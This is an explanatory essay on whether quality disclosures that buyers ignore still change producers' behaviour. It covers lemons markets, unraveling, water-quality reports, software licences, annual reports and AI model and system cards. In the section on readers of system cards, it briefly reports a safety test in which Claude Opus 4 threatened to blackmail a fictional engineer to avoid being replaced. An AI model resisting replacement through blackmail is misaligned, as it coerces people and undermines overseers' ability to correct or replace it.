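# Do quality disclosures that buyers do not read change what producers do? From water reports to AI system cards

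## What can a buyer know about quality, and what does disclosure add?

Quality disclosure means publishing facts about how good, or how dangerous, a product is. Governments require it of carmakers, food companies, restaurants and water utilities, and some producers publish without any legal duty. The argument for disclosure is that buyers in many markets cannot tell what they are getting, so a producer who cuts corners may not lose customers. Economists have studied such markets since about 1970. In much of their theory they assume that buyers, or enough of them, read and understand what producers publish, which is often doubtful.

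A household on the public water supply gets a yearly report from its utility listing the substances tested for, the level of each and the legal limit. The people who live there can already tell whether the water looks cloudy, whether it smells of chlorine and how quickly scale builds up in the kettle, but even after years of drinking it they will not know how much arsenic it contains. If one of them falls ill, the water is only one of many possible causes. To stop using the utility's water, they would have to move or live on bottled water.

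### What buyers can find out for themselves

Economists sort goods by when, if ever, the buyer learns their quality. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good, which buyers must inspect before they buy, and wine as an example of an experience good, whose quality buyers learn by consuming it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase. These categories fit single qualities better than whole products. The taste of tap water, for example, is an experience quality, but its arsenic content is a credence quality, though a household could pay a laboratory to test for it.

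Darby and Karni's problem is clearest in repairs and medical treatment. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, describe two conditions behind it. First, the mechanic knows what the car needs, but the owner does not. Second, it is cheaper for one garage to both diagnose and repair the car, so the owner gets advice from the same person who sells the repair. The owner can see afterwards that the car runs, but never learns whether half the work would have been enough.

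Some evidence suggests that sellers take advantage of buyers who know less. Chiu and Karni cite a finding from the Swiss canton of Ticino, where the general population had about a third more operations than doctors and their relatives did. Patients who know more seem to get less unnecessary surgery, though doctors' families may also differ from other people in their health and their willingness to have operations. A field experiment with taxis in Athens provides stronger evidence because the researchers varied what the passengers appeared to know. Drivers took passengers who seemed not to know the best route on significantly longer detours.

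A car repair requires someone to diagnose what the car needs, but a household already knows it needs clean water and is unsure only whether it is getting it. In both cases, the seller can deliver less than the buyer thinks, with little risk that the buyer will ever find out.

### The lemons problem

A market can go wrong when buyers learn an item's quality only after buying it. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) examined markets in which sellers know the quality of each item and buyers know only the average. His example was used cars, and "lemon" is American slang for a bad one.

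Suppose a good used car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner, while a lemon is worth $4,000 to a buyer and $3,000 to its owner. Half the cars are good. Buyers who cannot tell which is which will offer at most the average value, $7,000. Owners of good cars will not sell at that price, so only lemons are for sale. Once buyers work this out, they offer no more than $4,000, and lemons sell for between $3,000 and $4,000. The good cars go unsold, even though a buyer would value each one at $2,000 more than its owner does.

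Whether good cars sell depends on what share of the cars are good. If four in five are good, the average is $8,800 and the owners of good cars are willing to sell, though they get less than their cars are worth and the owners of lemons get much more than theirs are worth. With these prices, the market for good cars breaks down when fewer than two-thirds of the cars are good.

The outcome is worse in Akerlof's own model, where no car sells at any price. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car of quality *x* at *x*, and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so every car has a price that would leave both better off. But at a market price *p* of 2 or less, owners offer only the cars they value at *p* or less. Those cars have an average quality of *p*/2, so the average car on offer is worth 1.5 × *p*/2 to a buyer, or three-quarters of the price. Above 2, all the cars are on offer, but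 the average one is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. If both sides could see quality and buyers had enough money, every car would be sold, and the average gain would be half a unit of utility per car.

Real markets seldom vanish like this, and Akerlof said he chose cars for concreteness rather than realism. His evidence was weaker than his reasoning. He argued that higher medical insurance premiums drive out the healthy and leave the insurer with the sick, and he cited a 1956 survey in which 63 per cent of Americans aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance but only 31 per cent of those over 65 did. The drop fits his argument, but it could also reflect people losing their insurance when they stopped working, since he notes that most medical insurance was group insurance that came with a job.

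A remark in the introduction to Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" matters more for what producers do than the paper's vanishing market. When buyers judge by an average, most of the return to good quality goes to the sellers as a group, and little reaches the seller who paid for the improvement. Suppose a hundred sellers of equal size share a market, and one of them makes its product worth $10 more. The average rises by ten cents, and so does the price that this seller can charge, so it would lose money by spending more than ten cents a unit on the improvement.

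Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the effects of uncertainty about quality. A guarantee moves the risk of a bad product from buyer to seller. A brand name lets buyers retaliate by not coming back. But both need a buyer who notices that something went wrong, and with a credence good the buyer usually doesn't. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of the field, observes that warranties are uncommon for professional services for this reason, and almost unheard of for hospital care. Licensing does not require the customer to notice anything, but it mostly concerns inputs such as training and staffing, and a licence does not distinguish an excellent practitioner from a barely adequate one.

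### Disclosure, certification and labels

The remaining remedy is to supply the missing information. A disclosure is a producer's published statement about the quality or risk of what it sells. Some disclosures are voluntary, as when a hospital announces that most of its medical staff are board certified. The law requires others, such as the fuel economy results that American carmakers must measure and report to the Environmental Protection Agency. In certification, someone other than the seller checks quality against a standard and states the result. The Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, which American fire insurers set up in 1894, tested electrical fittings for a fee and reported on their safety. A label is a short mark or grade that summarises a disclosure or certification, such as a film's letter rating.

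Dranove and Jin count all of these as quality disclosure, provided an outsider could verify the information, a condition that excludes ordinary advertising. The verification cost of a claim is the money, time, skill and access needed to find out whether it is true, and it varies greatly. Akerlof mentions Indian housewives who had to pick stones out of rice from the bazaar, where someone had added them on purpose and matched them to the grains in colour and shape. That took patience and good eyesight. Testing water for arsenic takes a laboratory, and checking a hospital's death rate takes the records of many patients and a way to adjust for how sick they were on arrival.

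Here disclosure has an advantage over leaving each buyer to investigate. A laboratory test costs the same whether one household relies on it or a hundred thousand do, so a check that no single buyer would pay for can be well worth making once for everybody. A standard format also lets buyers compare one seller with another, which word of mouth does badly. None of this removes the verification cost. It moves the cost to whoever does the checking, and if nobody checks, the buyer is back to taking the seller's word. (Whether certifiers have good reason to be honest is a separate matter.)

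AI developers publish similar documents. A model card is a developer's description of an AI model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is a longer document that the developer publishes with an AI system, covering its capabilities, safety tests, safeguards and remaining risks. An AI safety label is a short mark or grade for AI products that meet a safety standard. Someone who uses a chatbot at work is in much the same position as the household with its tap water. They can judge whether the answers are useful, but not how well the safeguards would withstand a skilled attacker.

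### What "unread" can mean

When people complain that nobody reads these documents, they may mean any of three situations, and what a disclosure could still do depends on which one applies.

In the simplest case, a household recycles its water report without opening it. The household learns nothing from the report, not even whether the results were good, so better tables and plainer words will not help.

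In another household, somebody does open the water report and finds four parts per billion of an unfamiliar contaminant, under a limit of ten. The reader still cannot tell whether that is good, or whether it is worse than last year's level or the next town's. Clearer presentation might help. A label might help more, if it summarises the right things.

The remaining possibility is that the report has careful readers but none of them is a buyer. They might include an official at the regulator, a local reporter or a manager at a neighbouring utility, and the utility's own staff had to read the figures to write the report. The report would look like a complete failure in a survey of customers, but the survey would not measure whether the utility had changed anything because of those other readers. A disclosure is unread, in the sense that matters for producers, if almost no buyer opens it, even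 if other people do.

Dranove and Jin write that governments used to intend disclosure mainly for officials who could fine a business or shut it down. More recent schemes target consumers and expect their choices to determine what happens to firms that score badly. These schemes therefore depend on the audience least likely to read the disclosures.

### Why sellers might publish without a law

According to a well-known argument, governments should not need to require disclosure, because sellers will publish voluntarily. Dranove and Jin credit it to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who each published a version in 1981. Economists call the process unraveling.

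Suppose four firms sell household water filters. To a buyer who knew their quality, A's filter would be worth $40, B's $30, C's $20 and D's $10. Each firm knows its own quality and can prove it at no cost. Buyers know that the four qualities exist but not which firm has which. If no firm discloses its quality, buyers pay each of them the average, $25. That is more than C's and D's filters are worth, but A could publish its test results and charge $40. Once A does, buyers know that the best filter is not among the other three, and they will pay less for those.

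| Firms still silent | What buyers pay a silent firm | Best silent firm, and what it gets by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | $25 | A, $40 |
| B, C, D | $20 | B, $30 |
| C, D | $15 | C, $20 |
| D | $10 | D, $10 |

At the end only D has nothing to gain by publishing, so buyers can infer its quality from its silence as surely as from a test result. They then know every producer's quality without any law requiring disclosure. If markets worked like this, a compulsory scheme that cost anything to run would be a waste of money.

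Sellers often don't disclose quality voluntarily. Dranove and Jin note that restaurants usually didn't show customers their hygiene reports until regulation forced them to, and that highly ranked hospitals tend to advertise their rankings while average ones stay silent. They list eight assumptions behind the prediction that sellers will disclose voluntarily. Several of these are strong, and a few fail in the filter market.

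Cost can stop the unraveling halfway. If testing and publishing cost a firm $6 per filter sold, A and B still come out ahead by disclosing. C would collect $20 and keep $14, but it gets $15 by staying silent alongside D. Buyers can then infer only that a silent firm is C or D, and D earns $5 more than its filter is worth. Dranove and Jin report Boyan Jovanovic's 1982 result that compulsory disclosure is excessive from society's point of view when cost is the only reason for silence. In this example, if the same buyers would buy the same filters anyway, forcing C and D to publish uses up $12 to shift $5 from D to C.

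Disclosure must also be truthful. If D can claim a $40 filter and nobody can check, all four firms will claim one, and the price goes back to $25. This can happen when claims are too expensive to verify.

Buyers must also know that the seller has the information. A silent firm may never have run the test, in which case its silence is much weaker evidence of poor quality. A seller can also choose not to find out. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it must publish everything it finds. Similarly, a utility that does not test for a contaminant has no reading to report. There may also be subjects that every firm in an industry wants to avoid. Cigarette makers were all reluctant to disclose long-term harm, including any whose cigarettes were less harmful than the rest, because the disclosure would have lowered buyers' opinion of every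 brand.

### Whether buyers infer the worst

Even when all those conditions hold, the argument requires buyers to notice that a firm has said nothing, ask themselves why, and value its product less as a result. Suppose they instead treat every silent filter as an average one worth $25. A and B publish because their filters are worth more than that, at $40 and $30. C and D say nothing and collect $25 each for filters worth $20 and $10. Only the makers of the better filters disclose their quality, and the people who buy the worst filter overpay the most, by $15.

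Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a simple laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A sender held information that a receiver lacked and chose whether to disclose it. The receiver then had to act on the disclosure or the silence. The experimenters also asked senders how they believed receivers would act, and receivers what they believed a sender's silence meant. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, whereas under full unraveling they would have revealed everything except the very worst.

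Participants' stated beliefs help explain why. How much senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and on average those expectations were accurate. Receivers acted in line with their own beliefs, but many overestimated quality when a sender disclosed nothing, at least without repeated feedback.

A laboratory game differs greatly from a shop, and one difference favors the theory. The receivers were shown directly that a sender had stayed silent. A household that never looks for a report on its water filter will not notice that there isn't one, and can hardly draw a conclusion from its absence. The qualification about feedback matters even more for credence goods. People may learn to distrust silence if they repeatedly find out what sellers were hiding, but buyers of an untested filter never learn how well it works. Unraveling is therefore least likely in the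 markets where buyers most need the information.

But a producer may have to publish even if only some buyers reason correctly about silence. If the rest assume average quality, and each buyer pays what they think the filter is worth, C has to publish once more than half of its customers are sceptical of silence. D can stay silent and keep selling to the others.

If the law compels publication, C and D must publish whether or not anyone is sceptical, so buyers could find out how good each filter is. The law does not, by itself, give either firm a reason to make a better filter. If buyers read the published figures, C can raise its price by $10 when it brings its filter up to B's standard. If they ignore the figures and pay $25 for any filter on the shelf, C earns nothing from the improvement. The water utility is in the same position with a household that doesn't read its report, since the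 bill is the same at any level of arsenic. If a compulsory report changes what such a utility does, the pressure has to come from somebody other than the customer.

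## Who reads disclosures?

Researchers can measure readership by asking people whether they read a disclosure or by counting how often people open it online. Surveys can undercount readers, because people forget what they have read, or overcount them, because some claim to have read things they haven't. Website records are more exact, but they miss copies kept elsewhere and don't measure whether anyone understood the page. The figures for water reports come from surveys, while those for software licences and company accounts come from website records.

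### Households and their water reports

Since 1999, most American community water systems have had to give their customers a yearly report. In August and September 2002, Gallup telephoned 1,000 households for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and asked about it. According to EPA's *Analysis and Findings of The Gallup Organization's Drinking Water Customer Satisfaction Survey* (2003), 37 per cent remembered seeing the report and 78 per cent of those had read it, or 29 per cent overall. These figures probably exclude the 19 per cent who said they had a private well, and so do not receive the report, because EPA's count of 232 readers is 29 per cent of about 800 people.

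The year before, the Water Quality Association, a trade body for companies that sell filters and other water treatment equipment, had found that only 17 per cent recalled receiving and reading the report. EPA suggests that timing may explain the difference, because Gallup called one or two months after the reports arrived and the association conducted its survey about seven months after. If so, many people who read the report had forgotten it about seven months later.

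Later surveys asked different questions. *Utility Approaches to Evaluating the Effectiveness of Consumer Confidence Reports* (Evans and Carpenter, 2019) reviews several of them, including one by Lazo and colleagues and one by Carpenter and Roberson. Two industry bodies have published more recent polls. The Water Quality Association published *Survey Shows Majority of Households Don't Read Water Quality Reports* in 2017, and the American Water Works Association (AWWA), whose members include utilities, published *National survey shows high confidence in U.S. tap water* in 2020.

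| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Water Quality Association, 2001 | Receiving and reading the report | 17% |
| Gallup for EPA, 2002 | Reading the report | 29% |
| Lazo and colleagues, 2004 | Reading the report (an estimate for all customer households) | 35% |
| Carpenter and Roberson, 2013 | Receiving a report within about three years | 49.5% |
| Water Quality Association, 2017 | Receiving the report (everyone except the 62% who said no or didn't know) | 38% |
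| AWWA, 2020 | Receiving any communication from the utility | 28% |

Only the top three rows are about reading, despite the headline on the 2017 poll. The sponsors also have opposing interests, since doubts about tap water help sell filters, while utilities want their customers to trust it. Still, in the surveys that asked about reading, between about a sixth and a third of households said they read the water report. On those figures, it is not strictly an unread disclosure.

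Some households had little chance to read the report. Gallup found that people in apartments, townhouses and condominiums were half as likely to see it as those in houses and mobile homes. The delivery rule could explain this gap. According to EPA's *Consumer Confidence Report (CCR) Rule Retrospective Review Summary* (2012), utilities must deliver the report to customers who pay a water bill, but need only make a "good faith" effort to reach everyone else, such as posting it online or in public places. A tenant whose landlord pays for the water may therefore never receive one.

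People who do open the report often struggle with it. Evans and Carpenter cite a study by Roy and colleagues, who found that a national sample of reports required eleven to fourteen years of schooling to read, when health advice to the public should require six or seven. People in EPA's focus groups also had trouble with decimals, so EPA makes utilities state legal limits as numbers of at least one. Some commenters on the rule objected that 29 parts per billion of arsenic looks like more than 0.029 parts per million, though the amounts are equal. In Evans and Carpenter's 2018 survey of utilities, 39 per cent said their customers had difficulty telling whether a detected level was a concern.

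Few readers act on what they find. Of Gallup's 232 readers, 7 per cent changed how they used tap water, or 2 per cent of the 800. EPA took this to mean that the reports had not alarmed anyone. That may be right, since by its own count 94 per cent of Americans were drinking water that met federal standards, so most readers had no bad news to act on. Evans and Carpenter describe a more discouraging experiment, in which Johnson (2003) varied how a report presented contaminant levels. Some versions stated in bold type that the utility had broken a limit, but readers' overall opinion of the water and the utility did not change.

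Better figures on readership may already exist. In 2012 EPA set out how utilities could deliver the report electronically, and estimated that they would save the most money by printing a web address on the water bill. This probably reduces readership, because households have to look up the report, but it also lets the utility count visits. Evans and Carpenter reported that 40 of 166 utilities had counted visits, but did not report the counts.

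### Software licences and company accounts

Hardly anyone opens a disclosure that takes a click to see. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. One or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, which says what buyers may do with a program and what they can claim if it fails. Most of those who opened it read only a small part.

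In an earlier version of the paper (2009), which covered 66 companies, Bakos and colleagues describe using a month of browsing records from a panel of households. The records showed every page each person visited and the time spent on it. The researchers counted anyone who kept the licence open for at least one second as having opened it, a standard that overstates how many people read it. The method misses people who read the licence later, while installing the program, but they have usually paid by then.

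The few shoppers who opened licences did so more often for small companies, and for products they might find suspicious, such as free software, than for large, established firms. A seller with no reputation may therefore face somewhat more scrutiny than the average suggests. Even so, Bakos and colleagues judged that this market had far too few readers to discipline sellers on everyone else's behalf, though they allowed that sellers' concern for their reputation might still do so. They also doubted that easier access to the licences would help. Comparing sellers online is already easy, so the obstacle seems to be the effort of reading and understanding the contract.

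Investors have more reason to make that effort. American public companies file an annual report, called a 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which puts it on a public server. *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (Loughran and McDonald, 2017) counts requests in the server's records from 2003 to 2012. The average publicly traded firm's report drew only 28.4 requests immediately after filing. Reports from firms without publicly traded shares drew nearly as many, which suggests that people choosing shares made few of the requests.

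The count covers only requests to the SEC's server, but investors can get the information in a 10-K elsewhere, from services such as Bloomberg. The count also doesn't distinguish a student from a fund manager with a billion dollars to invest, who matters far more to the company. So 28.4 is a poor estimate of how much attention a report gets. Share prices offer a different kind of evidence, because they should move if investors with enough money have read something new.

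### Information that reaches prices late

In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018) looked for that movement in the annual and quarterly reports of American public companies from 1995 to 2014. Companies tend to reuse last year's text, so a change in wording may mean something has happened. The researchers scored how closely each report matched the one from a year earlier. One of their four measures compares how often each word occurs and gives identical texts a score of 1. On this measure, "We expect demand to increase" scores 0.91 against the same sentence with "worldwide" added, and 0.40 against "We expect weakness in sales".

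They then calculated what an investor would have earned by buying shares in the companies whose reports had changed least and betting against those whose reports had changed most. After allowing for standard measures of risk, this strategy earned between 0.34 and 0.58 per cent a month over the following year. When the researchers looked only at the section on risk factors, it earned up to 1.88 per cent a month. Of the changes, 86 per cent were negative in tone, yet share prices did not react, on average, when the reports came out.

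On 23 February 2010 Baxter International, a medical products company, published an annual report that mentioned recalls 50 per cent more often than the previous year's, and its Colleague infusion pump almost three times as often. The report also warned that further charges for the pump might be substantial. The share price did not move. Two months later the *New York Times* reported that American regulators were tightening the rules on infusion pumps, and then that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. The shares fell by more than 20 per cent in the two weeks around those articles.

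Baxter's report contained a useful warning that investors missed. The later fall in its shares is not evidence that they eventually read the report, since the news from the regulator would have hurt the shares anyway. Cohen and colleagues found that the professional analysts who covered these companies also generally failed to take the changes into account, and that later earnings fell short of their expectations. This is a reason to doubt that intermediaries will read disclosures on the public's behalf.

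Closer reading seems to make a difference. Cohen and colleagues used the SEC's download records to identify reports for which many investors had also downloaded the previous year's version, presumably to compare the two. Those companies' share prices reacted more at the time of filing and drifted less afterwards. Investors may choose to look closely at companies that are already in the news, so the comparison doesn't prove that closer reading caused the difference. But it fits the view that the information was available and that most of the delay in prices came from inattention.

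An investor who spots a warning in a company's report can profit by trading on it, and a large enough trade changes the share price for everybody, including shareholders who have never opened a report. By contrast, a householder who spots a high arsenic reading in a water report can buy bottled water, but that does not make the neighbours' water any safer.

### Who reads model cards and system cards

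For AI models there is one early experiment, which measured downloads rather than reading. *Systematic Analysis of 32,111 AI Model Cards Characterizes Documentation Practice in AI* (Liang et al., 2024) studied the cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models for download. Most of the heavily downloaded models had a card. Developers usually filled in the section on training but were much more likely to leave out evaluation, limitations and environmental impact. Even a careful reader would often have learned little about what could go wrong.

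The researchers then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had a sparse card or none, and weekly downloads rose moderately. Some people may have read the new cards and liked what they saw, but a fuller card could also make a model easier to find in a search. People who download a model to build something with it are also more like trade buyers than consumers, so their behaviour is a weak guide to whether somebody who pays for a chatbot reads about its safeguards.

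A system card is usually a file on the developer's own website. The developer can count requests for the file, but unless it publishes the count, outsiders cannot tell how many people have read the card or how many of them were customers. The count would also have the same gaps as the SEC's, since people can share the file or read a summary instead.

Some readers of system cards are known because they write about what they read. Reviewers on forums such as LessWrong, where people discuss the risks of AI, go through new cards at length. Journalists read them for stories. In May 2025 many news outlets reported a test from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, in which the model threatened to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. Far more people must have heard about that test than ever opened the card. Outside evaluators who have tested a model can check its card against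 their own results, and rival developers can compare the tests and safeguards it describes with their own, but neither group has to say publicly that it has done so.

Water customers also get much of their information second-hand. Among 140 people who told Gallup they remembered seeing information about tap water, 66 per cent named the media as a source and 38.5 per cent named the water company. The sample is small, and the question was about any information, not just the yearly report.

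### The case that unread disclosure fails

The best-known case against relying on disclosure is *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), by the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. They argue that disclosure laws mostly fail in their purpose of helping people make better decisions. For such a law to work, lawmakers must pick the right facts, the business must present them properly, and the customer must notice the document, read it, understand it and use it. Failure at any step is enough to leave the decision unchanged.

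Ben-Shahar and Schneider do not think better drafting can solve this. Many of the decisions are complicated, so a document short and plain enough to read has to leave out things that matter. People also receive too many disclosures to read them all. A household might find time for its water report if that were the only disclosure it received, but it also gets loan terms, privacy policies, medical consent forms and software licences. Lawmakers keep adding more because a new disclosure rule costs the government little and offends few people.

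Most of the readership figures suggest that few people read disclosures. Almost nobody opens a software licence, and even investors with money at stake overlook warnings in annual reports. Up to a third of households say they read their water report, but hardly any of them do anything differently afterwards.

None of this shows that disclosures fail to change what producers do. That conclusion also requires that disclosures can affect producers only through buyers' choices, which is doubtful for water. According to the Transparency Policy Project (2022), in *Disclosing Contaminants to Improve Drinking Water Safety*, the yearly reports were meant to help people make better choices about tap water and to make utilities more vigilant about contaminants. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument counts heavily against the first purpose. It rules out the second only if customers are the only people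 whose reaction a utility cares about, but every utility must also send a copy of its report to the regulator.

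## Why might a disclosure that buyers ignore still change producers?

A producer might respond to a report that its customers ignore because a regulator also receives it, but there are other possible reasons. A few customers may read the report, and the producer may improve its product for everyone to avoid losing them. A false figure may expose the producer to a lawsuit. Managers may learn something from compiling the report. The producer may also overestimate how many people will read it. Several of these reasons can apply at once, and they are hard to separate in practice, but which producers improve, and when, should depend on which reasons apply.

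### A few buyers who read

Some buyers, the informed minority, read or check claims about quality. A seller that cannot tell them from other buyers has to offer everyone the same product, so it may keep quality up to avoid losing the informed ones.

The share needed depends on the seller's costs. Suppose a maker of water filters charges a price *p* and can make each filter well, at a cost of *cH*, or badly, at a cost of *cL*. Informed buyers, a share *s* of the total, refuse a bad filter, while everyone else buys either kind. A seller of good filters earns *p* − *cH* for each potential buyer. A seller of bad filters earns more on each sale, *p* − *cL*, but sells only to the remaining share, 1 − *s*. Honesty pays if

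*p* − *cH* ≥ (1 − *s*)(*p* − *cL*),

which rearranges to

*s* ≥ (*cH* − *cL*) / (*p* − *cL*).

The top of the fraction is what the seller saves on each filter by cheating, and the bottom is what a cheat loses when an informed buyer refuses to buy. If a filter sells for $10 and costs $6 to make well or $5 to make badly, honesty is at least as profitable as cheating only if 20 per cent or more of buyers are informed. With a hundred potential buyers, an honest seller earns $4 from each, or $400. A cheat who loses twenty of them earns $5 from each of the remaining eighty, which is also $400.

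Few markets have that many readers. Suppose only 0.2 per cent of filter buyers are informed, which is about the share of software shoppers who opened a licence. A producer that cheats then loses 0.2 per cent of $5, or one cent, for each potential buyer, so it will stay honest only if cheating saves at most one cent a unit.

Price competition, which usually helps buyers, makes the condition harder to meet because sellers with thin margins have little to lose when a customer leaves. If rivals push the price of a filter down to $6.25, an honest seller makes only 25 cents on each one, and the informed share has to reach 80 per cent. At a price of $20, it has to reach only about 7 per cent.

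Informed buyers must also be able to leave, which a household on the public water supply can hardly do. And the seller must be unable to tell which buyers are informed. The Athens taxi drivers could guess which passengers knew the route. However, fewer informed buyers are needed if they tell others what they have read, as they may. If each informed buyer who leaves takes four uninformed ones along, only 4 per cent of the filter maker's buyers need to be informed.

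If producers respond to a disclosure because some customers read it, those with bad published results should lose sales, and those with the most sales to lose should improve first. A monopoly should not respond at all. Restaurants in Los Angeles fit this pattern. *Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014), a review of research on the psychology of disclosure, cites evidence that hygiene grades there changed where people ate and that restaurants then became cleaner.

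### Readers who can punish

An informed buyer who rejects a bad filter costs the seller $5, but an official who discovers the same defect may be able to fine the company or close its factory. The number of readers then matters much less than what one of them can do. If *q* is the chance that somebody detects bad quality and acts on it, and *L* is what the producer loses when that happens, honesty pays if

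*q* × *L* ≥ the saving from cheating.

Suppose the filter maker has 100,000 customers and saves $1 on each by cheating, or $100,000 a year. If 200 of them read the test results and leave, it loses $1,000 in profit, which is too little to deter it. But suppose there is also a 50 per cent chance that a regulator opens the report, a 40 per cent chance that the regulator then spots the problem, and a 50 per cent chance that the company is then punished. The overall chance of punishment is 10 per cent. If punishment costs the company $1 million, the expected penalty is $100,000, which together with the lost profit is more than the company saves by cheating.

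Publication helps by raising *q*, the chance that the regulator finds the defect. If the regulator could find it only by visiting the factory, and *q* was 1 per cent, the expected loss would be $10,000. A published test result might raise *q* to 10 per cent and the expected loss to $100,000, but only if the figures are accurate enough to reveal the problem, so someone still has to pay to verify them. *L*, the loss itself, is limited by what the company is worth. A company worth $300,000 cannot lose $1 million, so a small or failing producer may rationally take a risk that would deter a large one.

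Journalists, analysts, campaigners and other intermediaries can raise both numbers by reading a disclosure and passing on what matters. A reporter who understands the test results may alert a regulator who would have missed them, and may tell thousands of customers at once. In the United States, a federal rule requires employers to tell workers about hazardous chemicals but does not ban exposure to them. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman quote the legal scholar Cynthia Estlund's view that this rule affects employers' decisions more than employees', and has more effect where a union can interpret the information.

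Another of their examples concerns companies that must report releases of toxic chemicals to the EPA. Chatterji and Toffel studied what happened when an outside body began publicly grading firms on their environmental performance. Firms that received poor grades improved more than firms with better grades or none. The grades summarized the data in a form that was easy to repeat, which may have frightened managers. But poor performers also have the most room to improve, and a firm that has had an unusually bad year will often do better the next year anyway.

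Producers can't assume that intermediaries are watching either, since the professional analysts in the study by Cohen and colleagues mostly missed the warnings in company reports. But deterrence depends on how likely producers think they are to be caught, so one well-publicised fine could keep many of them honest for a while even if officials rarely read the disclosures.

If producers change to avoid punishment, they should respond most where the regulator has staff and can impose large fines, or where a local newspaper still covers the subject. Improvements should also cluster around whatever triggers the penalty. If the limit for a contaminant is ten parts per billion, a utility at twelve has a strong reason to get down to nine but much less reason to go on to three, even though a careful customer would value the further reduction too.

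### Statements that can be proved false

A company that sells a poor filter and says nothing about its quality may be hard to sue. If the company prints on the box that the filter removes 99 per cent of lead, a laboratory can show that the claim is false. Where the law punishes false statements, the company then has a reason to make the filter match the claim, even if no customer reads it, because a lawyer may use the claim as evidence years later.

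Here the penalty applies only when the statement doesn't match the product. A producer can avoid it by improving the product, but also by publishing the bad result honestly or using words too vague to be false. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman distinguish claims that outsiders can verify, such as a car's fuel economy, from those they can't, such as a doctor's opinion that a patient is ideally suited to a clinical trial. A duty to disclose the second kind creates little legal risk, because nobody can show what the doctor really believed.

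Lawyers can make a factual disclosure almost as safe. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman complain that companies fill their financial reports with obscure text to protect themselves from liability. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation on conflicts of interest, reproduces a notice from the stockbroker Charles Schwab stating that the firm, its staff, its consultants or their clients "may have" positions in the companies it discusses. That would probably be true whatever positions they held, so the notice gives Schwab no reason to reduce its conflicts.

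A disclosure that buyers ignore may still change what a company does if its managers don't want to make it. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals, does not require a company to adopt a code of ethics for its senior financial officers. A company without one must disclose this and explain why. The explanation can be a single sentence, but managers may adopt a code to avoid signing a statement that lawyers and reporters would quote if a scandal followed.

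If producers change because of legal exposure, we would expect them to improve the things they have made precise claims about and leave the rest alone. After a successful lawsuit, we would expect rivals to check their own figures or make their wording vaguer. The text of disclosures may therefore change a lot while the products stay the same, so researchers need to measure both.

### What managers learn from compiling the report

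A compulsory report can change what a company does by making it collect information that is useful to the company itself. If a factory has never measured its emissions, its managers may not know that one old valve causes half of them. Once they have to measure emissions for the report, they might find the valve and replace it because the leak wastes expensive material, without thinking about who will read the report.

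Managers may not collect useful information unless a law requires it, because measurement costs money and people often avoid bad news. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman cite research showing that investors tend to check their portfolios after the market has risen and avoid looking after it has fallen. A manager who suspects a problem may be similarly inclined to avoid testing for it, but a compulsory test removes that choice.

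The nearest evidence in their review comes from households rather than companies. Opower, an American company, worked with utilities to send people reports that compared their energy use with their neighbours' and gave tips on saving energy. Recipients cut their use by roughly 2 per cent. They had no customers or regulators to answer to, so the information or the reminder must have prompted the change. Researchers cannot say which, because the reports combined the comparison and tips with a reminder to think about energy.

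Some studies of such comparisons also found that people who learned they were using less than average then used more, though an evaluation of Opower did not. A manager who learns that a plant is cleaner than its rivals might likewise make less effort to keep it clean. How managers respond to a comparison depends on whether they already wanted to do better.

A researcher could separate the effect of measurement from the other routes by having some producers compile figures without publishing them. If those producers improve as much as the ones that publish, the readers made no difference. Timing would also help separate the routes, since managers see the figures first and could act before publication. Producers that were already measuring should hardly change, since a utility that copies existing test results into a customer report, for example, learns very little from it.

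### The audience that producers imagine

Producers may also overestimate how closely people are watching. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman gave the name "telltale heart effect" to disclosers' tendency to act as if their audience cared more about the disclosure than it does. The name comes from Edgar Allan Poe's story *The Tell-Tale Heart*, in which a murderer confesses because he imagines that the police can hear his victim's heart beating under the floorboards.

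A disclosure that buyers ignore might still change what a producer does, for two reasons. First, people generally overestimate how much others notice about them, which psychologists call the spotlight effect, and managers may make the same error about their company's reports. Second, managers may feel guilty about what they have to publish. A guilty manager might fix the problems even after learning that nobody had read the report, but one who had only overestimated the readership would no longer have a reason to.

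Restaurant menus offer some support. Most of the studies that Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman review found that printing calories on menus had little or no effect on what customers ordered, though one found an appreciable effect at Starbucks. Namba and colleagues compared the online menus of nine fast-food chains between 2005 and 2011. Five had outlets in areas that required calorie labels, and four did not. The five added more healthy main dishes than the four. But the change in average calories per main dish did not differ between the two groups, presumably because the five also added calories to their highest-calorie dishes.

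The evidence from household appliances is similar. Energy labels had rather weak effects on buyers, but manufacturers responded more strongly. A trend towards efficient products began right after the labels arrived. In the European Union, so many appliances earned the top grade, A, that regulators had to add A+ and A++.

Both examples fit the telltale heart effect, but neither shows that it was the cause. The Starbucks result shows that some customers do respond, and a manufacturer may want a good grade because large retailers ask for one. To establish the effect, researchers would have to find out how many people producers expected to read their disclosures and compare that with the number who did. They could then tell some producers the actual number and see whether those producers stopped trying to improve.

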